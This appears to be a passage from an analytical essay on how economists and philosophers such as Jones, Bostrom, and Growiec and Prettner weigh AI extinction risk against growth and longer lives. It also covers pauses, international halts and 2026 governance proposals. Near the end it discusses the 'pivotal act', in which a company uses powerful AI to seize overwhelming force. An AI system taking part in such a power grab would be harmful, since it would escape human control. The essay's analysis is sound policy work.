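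New products may raise the ceiling, a point Tom Houlden (2024) attributes to the economist Philip Trammell in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. Someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. If AI raised the ceiling by half, from 7 to 10.5, and ordinary progress left it at 7, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 38%. The cautious results in the first two columns depend on AI bringing more of what people already have rather than new products, which is a strange assumption about a technology that would take over invention.

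### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

In the last two columns of the table, AI also halves mortality, so life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. Even the planner with a gamma of 3 then accepts a risk of more than one in four.

Extra consumption improves each year of life, but only up to the ceiling. Longer lives add years, and in the model the second century of a life is as good as the first. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, since both change how many years people can expect to live. Faster growth adds little to the risk the planner would accept. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the planner with a gamma of 2 would still accept an extinction risk of about 26%, compared with 29% if growth also rose to 10%.

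This matters because plausible estimates of the risk fall between the columns. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in later work, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A planner with a gamma of 2 refuses a risk of 5% for 10% growth alone, though only just, and readily accepts 10% if AI also doubles life expectancy. So the decision rests largely on a medical forecast, and a life expectancy of 200 is an extreme one. (Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence also starts from life expectancy.)

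The planner might also care less about a person's 150th year than their 50th, for reasons other than discounting. Each additional year of life could add less value than the one before, as with consumption, and the planner would then accept less risk.

### The weight given to future people

In the first model, the number of future people makes no difference because growth comes only from AI. Every future generation therefore loses if the planner refuses AI, just as it would if humanity died out. This result seems to contradict Bostrom's argument that the size of the future makes safety far more important than speed.

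The second model allows growth without AI, and it leads back to Bostrom's conclusion. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the weight the planner gives to distant years approaches the weight given to the present.

Longer lives reverse this result. When Jones lowers the discount rate until later years count for almost as much as the present, planners with a gamma of 2 or 3 accept a 91% chance of extinction in return for a singularity and halved mortality. The birth rate stays fixed in this version, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much as the future without it.

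Jones replies that permanent population growth isn't essential. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles how long they live, and the planner doesn't discount the future. The population doubles, and a utilitarian planner accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction. That is still very high, but it is well below 91%, so population growth accounted for much of the earlier figure. The choice is also nearly the same as Cowen's bet, with twice as many years of life in place of a second Earth, and every reason for refusing that bet applies here too.

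A more practical objection is that both models compare using the AI with never having it. If people could get the same medicine from a safer AI 50 years later, waiting would deprive two generations of their extra century of life. A planner who cares nearly equally about thousands of later generations would consider that a small loss, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards zero.

### Growth without AI, and the option of waiting

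Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden extends the first model to include this option, with 2% growth while the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years it runs.

Adding 2% ordinary growth in the years without AI is enough to make the planner more cautious. With a gamma close to 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In some of Houlden's other cases, the planner no longer uses the AI at all. For example, with a gamma of 2 and a 2% discount rate, each year of life today is worth 6 and the whole future without AI is worth 325. The first year of AI would add about 2 to that, but the expected loss from extinction would be about 3.25. The extra 2% makes less difference when AI brings much faster growth.

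*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives another reason for caution about growth. It treats production as a chain, in which growth cannot accelerate much until AI has taken over nearly all the weak links, so the large gains are delayed. The risks may come sooner, because damage to a single link can be very costly. For example, someone might use an AI that excels only at software to attack the financial system. In the first model, every planner in the table would stop at once if early AI brought 5% growth instead of 10% and the yearly risk was still 1%.

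Houlden next considers a six-month pause before deploying an AI that brings 30% growth. He supposes that safety work during the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. When the pause doesn't help, the harm from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of extra safety, and the value of the future falls by around 0.4%.

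Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. The original post concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind this result. The code had searched only near its starting guess and missed better pause lengths further away. With the error fixed, pausing is the best choice in some cases where the original result was not to pause, so the table still in the post understates the case for waiting.

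Houlden warns against taking any of these numbers literally. They are based on the assumption that time alone makes AI safer, but a pause with no safety research would gain nothing. They also leave out what developers might learn about whether the AI is dangerous, and including this would strengthen the case for waiting.

### What safety is worth

Even if nobody can stop AI development, the planner can still ask how much to pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026, first released in 2025) estimate this in *The Economics of p(doom)* with a model like Jones's, in which AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth may reach 30% a year. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

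They begin with the largest immediate risk of extinction worth accepting. At a 3% discount rate, it is 45% for a gamma of 1 and 0.28% for a gamma of 1.5, which they consider realistic. For a gamma of 2 it is about one in 87,000.

These last two figures are far stricter than Jones's because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on a year of life, not because they have better evidence about AI. They set the value of a year at zero when consumption falls to the minimum for survival. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption with a gamma of 1.5, and 47,000 with a gamma of 2. If a year is instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper, the acceptable risk for a gamma of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. This undermines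 the claim that only almost perfectly safe AI is worth having, though their general finding that acceptable risk falls steeply as gamma rises still holds.

Their estimates of how much to pay avoid most of this problem because they use a gamma of 1, which values a year of life at about 11 years of consumption. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. It would give up 25% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance that the AI destroys humanity 50 years later.

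Losing 87.5% of consumption is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year becomes eight times richer in about seven years. The planner in effect agrees to reach each level of consumption about seven years later in return for certain survival. The people alive in those first seven years would bear nearly all of the hardship, since they would live on an eighth of what they could have had, and growth would not yet have made up the loss.

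How much to spend on safety also depends on more than people's willingness to pay, because the spending might not reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes this into account. Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Fighting it cost Americans nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

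In Jones's main case, the AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Gamma is 2, and future generations are given no weight. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This raises the mean outcome and narrows the spread, but it leaves everyone poorer during the decade.

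Jones then varies the assumptions:

| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the draws. In the remaining third, it was nearly always zero because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. For example, with an initial risk of 0.1% and the other assumptions unchanged, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

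So the argument for spending a lot doesn't require any concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach the same conclusion about catastrophes in general. They add that democratic governments could not adopt a policy based on the longtermist argument, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Jones's estimate is weakest on how much risk a given amount of money removes. He has no data on this, and the 8.1% average comes partly from his choice to treat everything from useless to highly effective spending as about equally likely.

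### One planner for everyone

Jones's planner uses a single gamma and the average American's consumption, but people differ in both. With a gamma of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, the AI should run until consumption reaches about $63,000 a year. If growth raises everyone's consumption in proportion, someone who lives on $20,000 would want it to run for 11 years and would accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who lives on $80,000 would never want it switched on. Jones makes the general point that poorer people have more to gain from growth and less reason to refuse the risk.

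The curve can't be extended to the very poor. With a gamma of 2, it gives a negative value to any year lived on less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700. Many people live on less than that, and they don't regard their lives as worse than death. A model for the whole world would need a different curve, and it isn't clear which way the answer would change.

Adding up individuals also hides the difference between many people dying separately and everyone dying together. Jones's planner is indifferent between a policy that kills 10% of the population for certain and one with a 10% chance of killing everybody, because each person faces the same 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is also the same, but the second policy's possible outcomes are far more widely spread. Jones notes that many people think the second policy is much worse. They would set lower limits on risk than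 he does. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this attitude. A group can replace members who die separately by having more children, but it can't recover if everyone dies together.

They also doubt that the choice should be determined by gamma. Economists estimate gamma from ordinary choices about income, such as how much people save to even out their consumption over time. In these models it determines both willingness to spread spending over a lifetime and willingness to risk extinction, though the two may have little to do with each other.

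Finally, no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Growiec and Prettner therefore treat a gamma of 1 or less as a rough guide to what these decision-makers might accept. At a gamma of 0.7, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in their model.

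## Launching superintelligence now, later or not at all

Jones's planner accepted a high risk of extinction mainly when AI lengthened people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts benefits and harms to people who already exist and gives no weight to people who will be born only if humanity survives. His earlier rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable future came from the opposite perspective, in which future generations matter far more than any delay.

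Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient immediately. Without it, the risk of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it keeps adding up. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom objects that this suggests people are safe if they refuse to play, when about 170,000 people die every day.

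### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once.

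If x is the chance of failure, launching now gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom told one reader that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be "highly misleading", because the calculation shows only which choice gives the longer average life. At exactly 97%, launching gives a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life and a 97% chance of immediate death, for an average of 42 years. Only someone who was risk-neutral about years of life, and cared about nothing else, would prefer that to 40 years.

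The threshold also depends on how many years the new medicine adds and who gets it. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in a hundred did, and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after success would be about 54 years and the threshold would fall to 25%.

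### How long to wait for safer AI

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom's next model supposes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed share each year. A short delay then makes a successful launch more likely, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk p has fallen to

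p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives a launch threshold of 18.6%. Under the model, someone who faces a lower risk should launch at once, and someone who faces a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far. If the risk halves each year, waiting achieves more, so the threshold drops to 3.4% and the wait from 50% is 3.9 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, because too many people would die while researchers made a small improvement, and someone who faces a 50% risk should launch at once. The longest waits therefore come at intermediate rates of progress.

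Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows how long he recommends waiting when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The last column, calculated from his formulas, shows the highest risk worth taking if safety never improves and the only choice is to launch now or never.

| What the model counts | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | Highest risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
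| Years of life | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Years discounted at 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| And life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| And diminishing value of extra life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference to the last column. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have.

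A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good outcome would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34%. The same outcome will still be available next year at lower risk, so a better outcome also makes it more important not to fail. Jones's planner could not wait in the model with infinite consumption, which is partly why almost any risk could be justified in that model when utility had no upper limit.

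Bostrom models risk aversion by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. On the square-root curve used earlier, 1,400 years are worth about 37.4 and 40 years about 6.3, so the threshold in his first result falls from 97% to 1 − 6.3/37.4, or about 83%. Bob, who values every year equally but squares the probability of success, has the same threshold.

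Bostrom uses a milder adjustment for risk aversion. Studies in health economics suggest raising years of life to a power between about 0.65 and 0.85, and he chooses 0.74, which would put the threshold in the first model at 93%. In the fullest version of the waiting model, with a starting risk of 50%, this much risk aversion lowers the risk at launch only from about 25% to 21%. The chooser still accepts a very wide spread of outcomes. Most of the caution in these models comes from the chance to make the AI safer, which would also persuade a risk-neutral person to wait.

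### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date also differs from person to person. By Bostrom's formula, with risk falling by 10% a year and no discounting, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the older person would wait about four months and the younger one nearly 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

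Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch, though he gives no figures. His conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the best launch date is earlier. But someone might think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the old have already had their share of years, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date is much later.

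Bostrom rejects this view because people may be tired of old age rather than of life, and a successful launch would restore their health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it provides little evidence about whether they would value their thousandth year as much, and such years make up most of the gain in the first model.

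### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Researchers may learn more about safety once they have the system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the future into a period before anyone can build AGI and a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the next year, then more slowly as the easier problems run out. The first 16 months of a pause would cut the risk by nearly half. If progress then slowed to 5% a year, another five years would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

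Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk today is 20%, and safety work is cutting it by 5% a year. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan in the model is to pause for 3.6 months when AGI arrives. If the chooser can speed up development as much as they like, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The faster plan launches nine years earlier, but at a risk of about 10.5% instead of 8.3%. At the model's death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would die over those nine years, which is why launching earlier is the better choice in the model despite the extra risk.

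Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It makes sense if most of the safety work can happen at the end, but that is an assumption of the model, and no data support it. The advice also requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom notes that the leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that lead at a few months.

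A pause can also produce evidence about whether the AI is safe, just as the forest owner's delay produced evidence about the value of the trees. In another model, developers start out unsure whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five figures in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to decide when to launch based on the results, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points, because passing the tests makes an earlier launch worthwhile. In both scenarios, this plan scores higher than the best fixed date. Developers get this gain only if they are willing to stop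 when a test fails.

### Counting only people alive today

The paper's readers disagreed most sharply over future generations. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might have died out long ago as a result. Another, Jan Kulveit, objected that the model leaves out much of what living people want, including for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

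Bostrom replied that the person-affecting perspective may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth working out separately, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He added that it describes how governments behave better than equal concern for all possible future people does, since they spend far more on current citizens than on preventing distant harms. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

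Another reader's calculation supports the critic. It uses Bostrom's simplest waiting model and assumes that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Under the same assumption, the best wait is at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's table. So even a modest concern for future people would overturn much of the advice to hurry, and Bostrom's reply that ethics has several parts easily allows for such concern.

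The same reader noticed that Bostrom's model, like Jones's, treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the second is certain to leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to the unequal results. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they don't explain why a planner should ignore the difference between losing most people and losing everyone.

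Other readers worried that the model has no outcome worse than death. For example, a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of such a life were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, each percentage point of probability for that outcome would lower the acceptable risk of extinction by two percentage points. A 10% chance would lower the threshold from 97% to 77%.

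Several readers also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom examines what happens if death rates fall before launch. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the recommended pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely death rates are to fall. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AI, but noted that technical progress had been slow so far.

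### The case for an international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to make it safe.

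Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. In 2025 its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher published a governance agenda that recommends building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide, before calling for a halt. Countries could then use it to jointly stop work on the most advanced systems. Building the switch early is useful even to people who are unsure about a halt, because a government without it can't stop later, whatever it learns.

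Bostrom's figures support these authors more than his slogan suggests. In the fullest version of his waiting model, with a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 14 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 50 years if it cuts it by 1%, and forever if it makes no progress. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how fast researchers can make it safer. Some disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on those facts, because the risk at launch would still be 22% after the 14 years and 60% after the 50, which only people who count only those alive now could find tolerable.

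### Whether a halt narrows the spread

A halt narrows the spread of possible outcomes only if people use the time to make AI safer or to find out whether it is safe. If developers later launch the same AI at the same risk, the halt has only delayed that risk.

Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, success is worth 1 and a future without superintelligence is worth 0.4. The chance that a launch would end in catastrophe is either 10% or 80%, with equal probability, so launching now has a 55% chance of success. If people learn during a halt which figure is right, they can launch in the safer case and hold back in the other.

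| Policy | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Halt for ever | 0.40 | 0 |
| Halt, learn, then decide | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| The same, with a 30% chance of collapse and a hasty restart | 0.545 | 0.16 |
| The same, with a 40% chance that nobody ever lifts the halt | 0.55 | 0.08 |

A halt that works raises the mean and narrows the spread, so a risk-neutral person and a cautious one should both want it. This advantage can disappear, as the last two rows show. In the fourth row, the agreement breaks down before anyone has learned much, and a rushed launch succeeds only 30% of the time. In the last, governments keep the ban even if the AI turns out to be safe.

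Bostrom gives several reasons to expect the halt to collapse. Some countries might cheat in secret programmes, or accuse others of cheating and start a conflict. Work could move to the least cooperative states or, if the rules exempt national security, into military projects with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the halt. When it ended, developers could use all the improvements at once. The jump in AI capabilities would be more dangerous than steady progress because nobody would have experience with the systems in between.

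One reader replied that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a proper one would also cover chips and algorithms. That is true, but a government can only attempt a pause, and has to allow for the chance that it fails. In the example, a risk-neutral person should attempt it if the chance of collapse is below about 29%. Someone who uses the square-root curve should attempt it up to 46%, because they place more value on the middling future that a pause protects.

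Stronger enforcement makes a halt less likely to collapse but more likely to become permanent. A world body able to stop every large AI project would be powerful, and Bostrom fears that it could lead to global totalitarianism. If its leaders were too cautious, they might keep extending the halt, and development could not continue anywhere else. A permanent ban alone lowers the mean and narrows the spread, as in the last row of the table. But a permanent tyranny could be worth much less than 0.4, in which case the halt would add a new disaster to the range of outcomes.

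Bostrom's model sets a level of risk at which to launch, so the remaining wait gets shorter as long as safety work keeps reducing the risk. One reader suspected that the model has the same fault, since it would give a three-year wait whenever anyone consulted it, but that would happen only if safety work stopped. A halt could use a similar threshold and end when the AI meets an agreed standard. Bostrom agrees that such a rule might be better than an outright ban, but doubts that regulators could define the standard precisely enough.

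He is more favourable to limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. A short suspension gives less time to learn than an open-ended halt, but it can work with a weaker enforcement body and lets less unused progress build up. It looks like the better option if safety work advances fastest in the first year or so after AGI becomes possible, but it achieves little if making AI safe takes decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

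### Proposals in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement prompted by the prospect of AI that automates AI research. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow progress deliberately. This resembles the first half of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan. They want the option to buy time but do not call for a halt now.

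*What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026) is about the new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made by mid-September. Concern about catastrophic risk had also put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

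Governments were divided when they met at the United Nations later that month. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He asked every country to license AI developers and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. This halt would be narrower than the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because companies could still build AI tools that people can control.

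On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew. Like Bostrom's plan with tests, the proposal makes the pace of development depend on evidence. OpenAI's leaders also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Bostrom's model of life expectancy would rarely support that choice, because without superintelligence everyone now alive would die at roughly the ages people die now.

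The main obstacle is that each side will stop only if the other does. Amodei said in December that the United States should pause only if China does too, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He called the chances of that "very low" but said "we should try". Wagman is more hopeful, arguing in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other, as long as each was confident enough that the other was also restrained.

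## Taking bigger gambles when failure looks likely

Some people expect AI to kill everyone and doubt that governments will agree to stop it. They may be drawn to gambles that nobody with better prospects would take, even if they don't like risk. FedEx was once in a similar position, when it couldn't pay a $24,000 fuel bill and a lender had just refused it a loan. Its founder took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which kept the business going for another week. Casino games lose money on average, and even in a fair game no betting system turns $5,000 into $24,000 more than about 21% of the time. But the company had little to lose, because $5,000 wouldn't have covered the fuel bill.

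### Clearing a threshold

Suppose a project succeeds only if its result is above a threshold T, and the possible results follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance of success is

Φ((m − T)/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

| Mean result | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
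|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units below the threshold | 0.1% | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| 1 unit below | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit above | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 makes success seven times as likely when the mean is one unit below the threshold, but cuts the chance of success from 97.7% to 84.1% when the mean is one unit above it. A developer that has fallen behind in a race therefore has a reason to take risks that the leader should avoid.

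A wider spread can improve the chance of success even if it lowers the mean. If doubling the spread also lowers the mean by half a unit, a project that started one unit below the threshold has a 6.7% chance, nearly three times what it had before. Doubling the spread helps as long as it less than doubles the shortfall. But while the mean is below the threshold, a wider spread can never lift the chance above 50%, because half of a bell curve is below its mean.

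None of this depends on liking risk. The spread is in how well the project goes, but the final outcome is either success or failure, so Bob and a risk-neutral person would both take the gamble below the threshold and refuse it above. They would do so even though the gamble raises the variance of the final outcome from 0.02 to 0.13 on either side of the threshold.

Biologists have used the same reasoning to explain how animals feed. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment in which small birds called yellow-eyed juncos could choose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. Well-fed birds preferred the constant feeder, and hungry birds preferred the variable one. A hungry bird may need an unusually large meal to survive the night, so a reliable but inadequate one is no use to it. The evidence from other animals is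 mixed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable rewards when food was easy to reach. When food took longer to reach, they became indifferent to the variation but did not come to prefer it.

A later version of the theory predicts that animals also become indifferent to risk when they are extremely well fed or extremely short of food. Under the formula, too, gambling helps most when the situation is bad but not hopeless. If the mean is five units below the threshold, doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 only raises the chance of success from practically zero to about one in 3.5 million.

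### Dying with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a global ban on advanced AI, wrote in April 2022 that humanity's position was close to hopeless. He thought that nobody had a workable plan for alignment and that if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world soon afterwards. He suggested that people working on the problem should stop hoping for survival and try to help humanity "die with dignity". The proposal appeared on April Fools' Day, but a colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and one answer at the end were jokes.

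Despite its name, the proposal was to keep trying to improve humanity's chances. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the log-odds. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,024, ten doublings would bring humanity to an even chance. The first would raise the probability of survival by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while the tenth would raise it by nearly 17 points. Someone who looks only at the probability may see no point in starting, but each doubling adds the same amount of dignity.

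This measure fits the threshold model well. If results follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails, the log-odds of success are proportional to (m − T)/s. Work that raises the mean by a fixed amount therefore adds the same number of bits whatever the starting mean.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts this part of the proposal, although he is much less pessimistic. He thinks people who believe they are doomed do better to maximise log-odds than to assume that alignment is easy in some particular way, because even if it is easy, it will probably be easy in a different way from the one they assumed.

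### Why desperate plans usually fail

Yudkowsky denied that the threshold model supports almost any wild scheme, although a person with a 2% chance might seem to have little to lose. One of his reasons was that people seldom stop at one convenient assumption. They decide they are doomed unless some idea works, so they may as well assume it does, and then do the same with the next problem. After three assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, their plan fits only one possible world in a thousand.

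He also expected plans to go worse than they seem likely to. Alignment is like rocket design, where a mistaken theory is far more likely to blow up the rocket than to send it further than planned. In such a field, he thought, a plan that seems certain to work might have a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has almost none.

A gamble can also widen the spread without reaching the threshold. If a student needs 60 marks to pass and expects exactly 40, switching to a method that yields either 30 or 50 adds risk, but the student fails either way. Other gambles could help reach the threshold but lower the mean so much that success becomes less likely. Suppose a safety group's expected outcome is one unit below the threshold, with a spread of 0.5, which gives it a 2.3% chance of success. It considers raising money by lying to the public about how much hope there is. The lie has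 a 10% chance of raising the mean by half a unit and a 90% chance of lowering it by half a unit, because people find out and stop trusting the group. The spread grows by about a sixth, but the chance of success falls to 1.7%. The lie would need about a 14% chance of working to keep the group's chance of success at 2.3%.

Yudkowsky similarly argued for honesty, because people will have to coordinate quickly if an unexpected opportunity appears, and they can't do that with someone who has been deceiving them. He added that breaking one's ethical rules for a plan that won't save the world sacrifices them without gaining anything. A supporter of his later call for an enforced treaty likewise warned in the discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* that the need for strong treaties doesn't excuse other schemes that merely sound as extreme.

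But Yudkowsky has also discussed a very large gamble, which he calls a pivotal act. An AI company would use a powerful system to gain overwhelming force, then use it for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same force would let the company dictate a new world order, and that governments would see the plan as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He thinks ordinary policy work would need unusual success to achieve the same restrictions, but he considers that success much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival. If he is right, taking the gamble means giving up a better chance for a worse one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since moved towards ordinary policy work, saying in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

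### Playing to your outs

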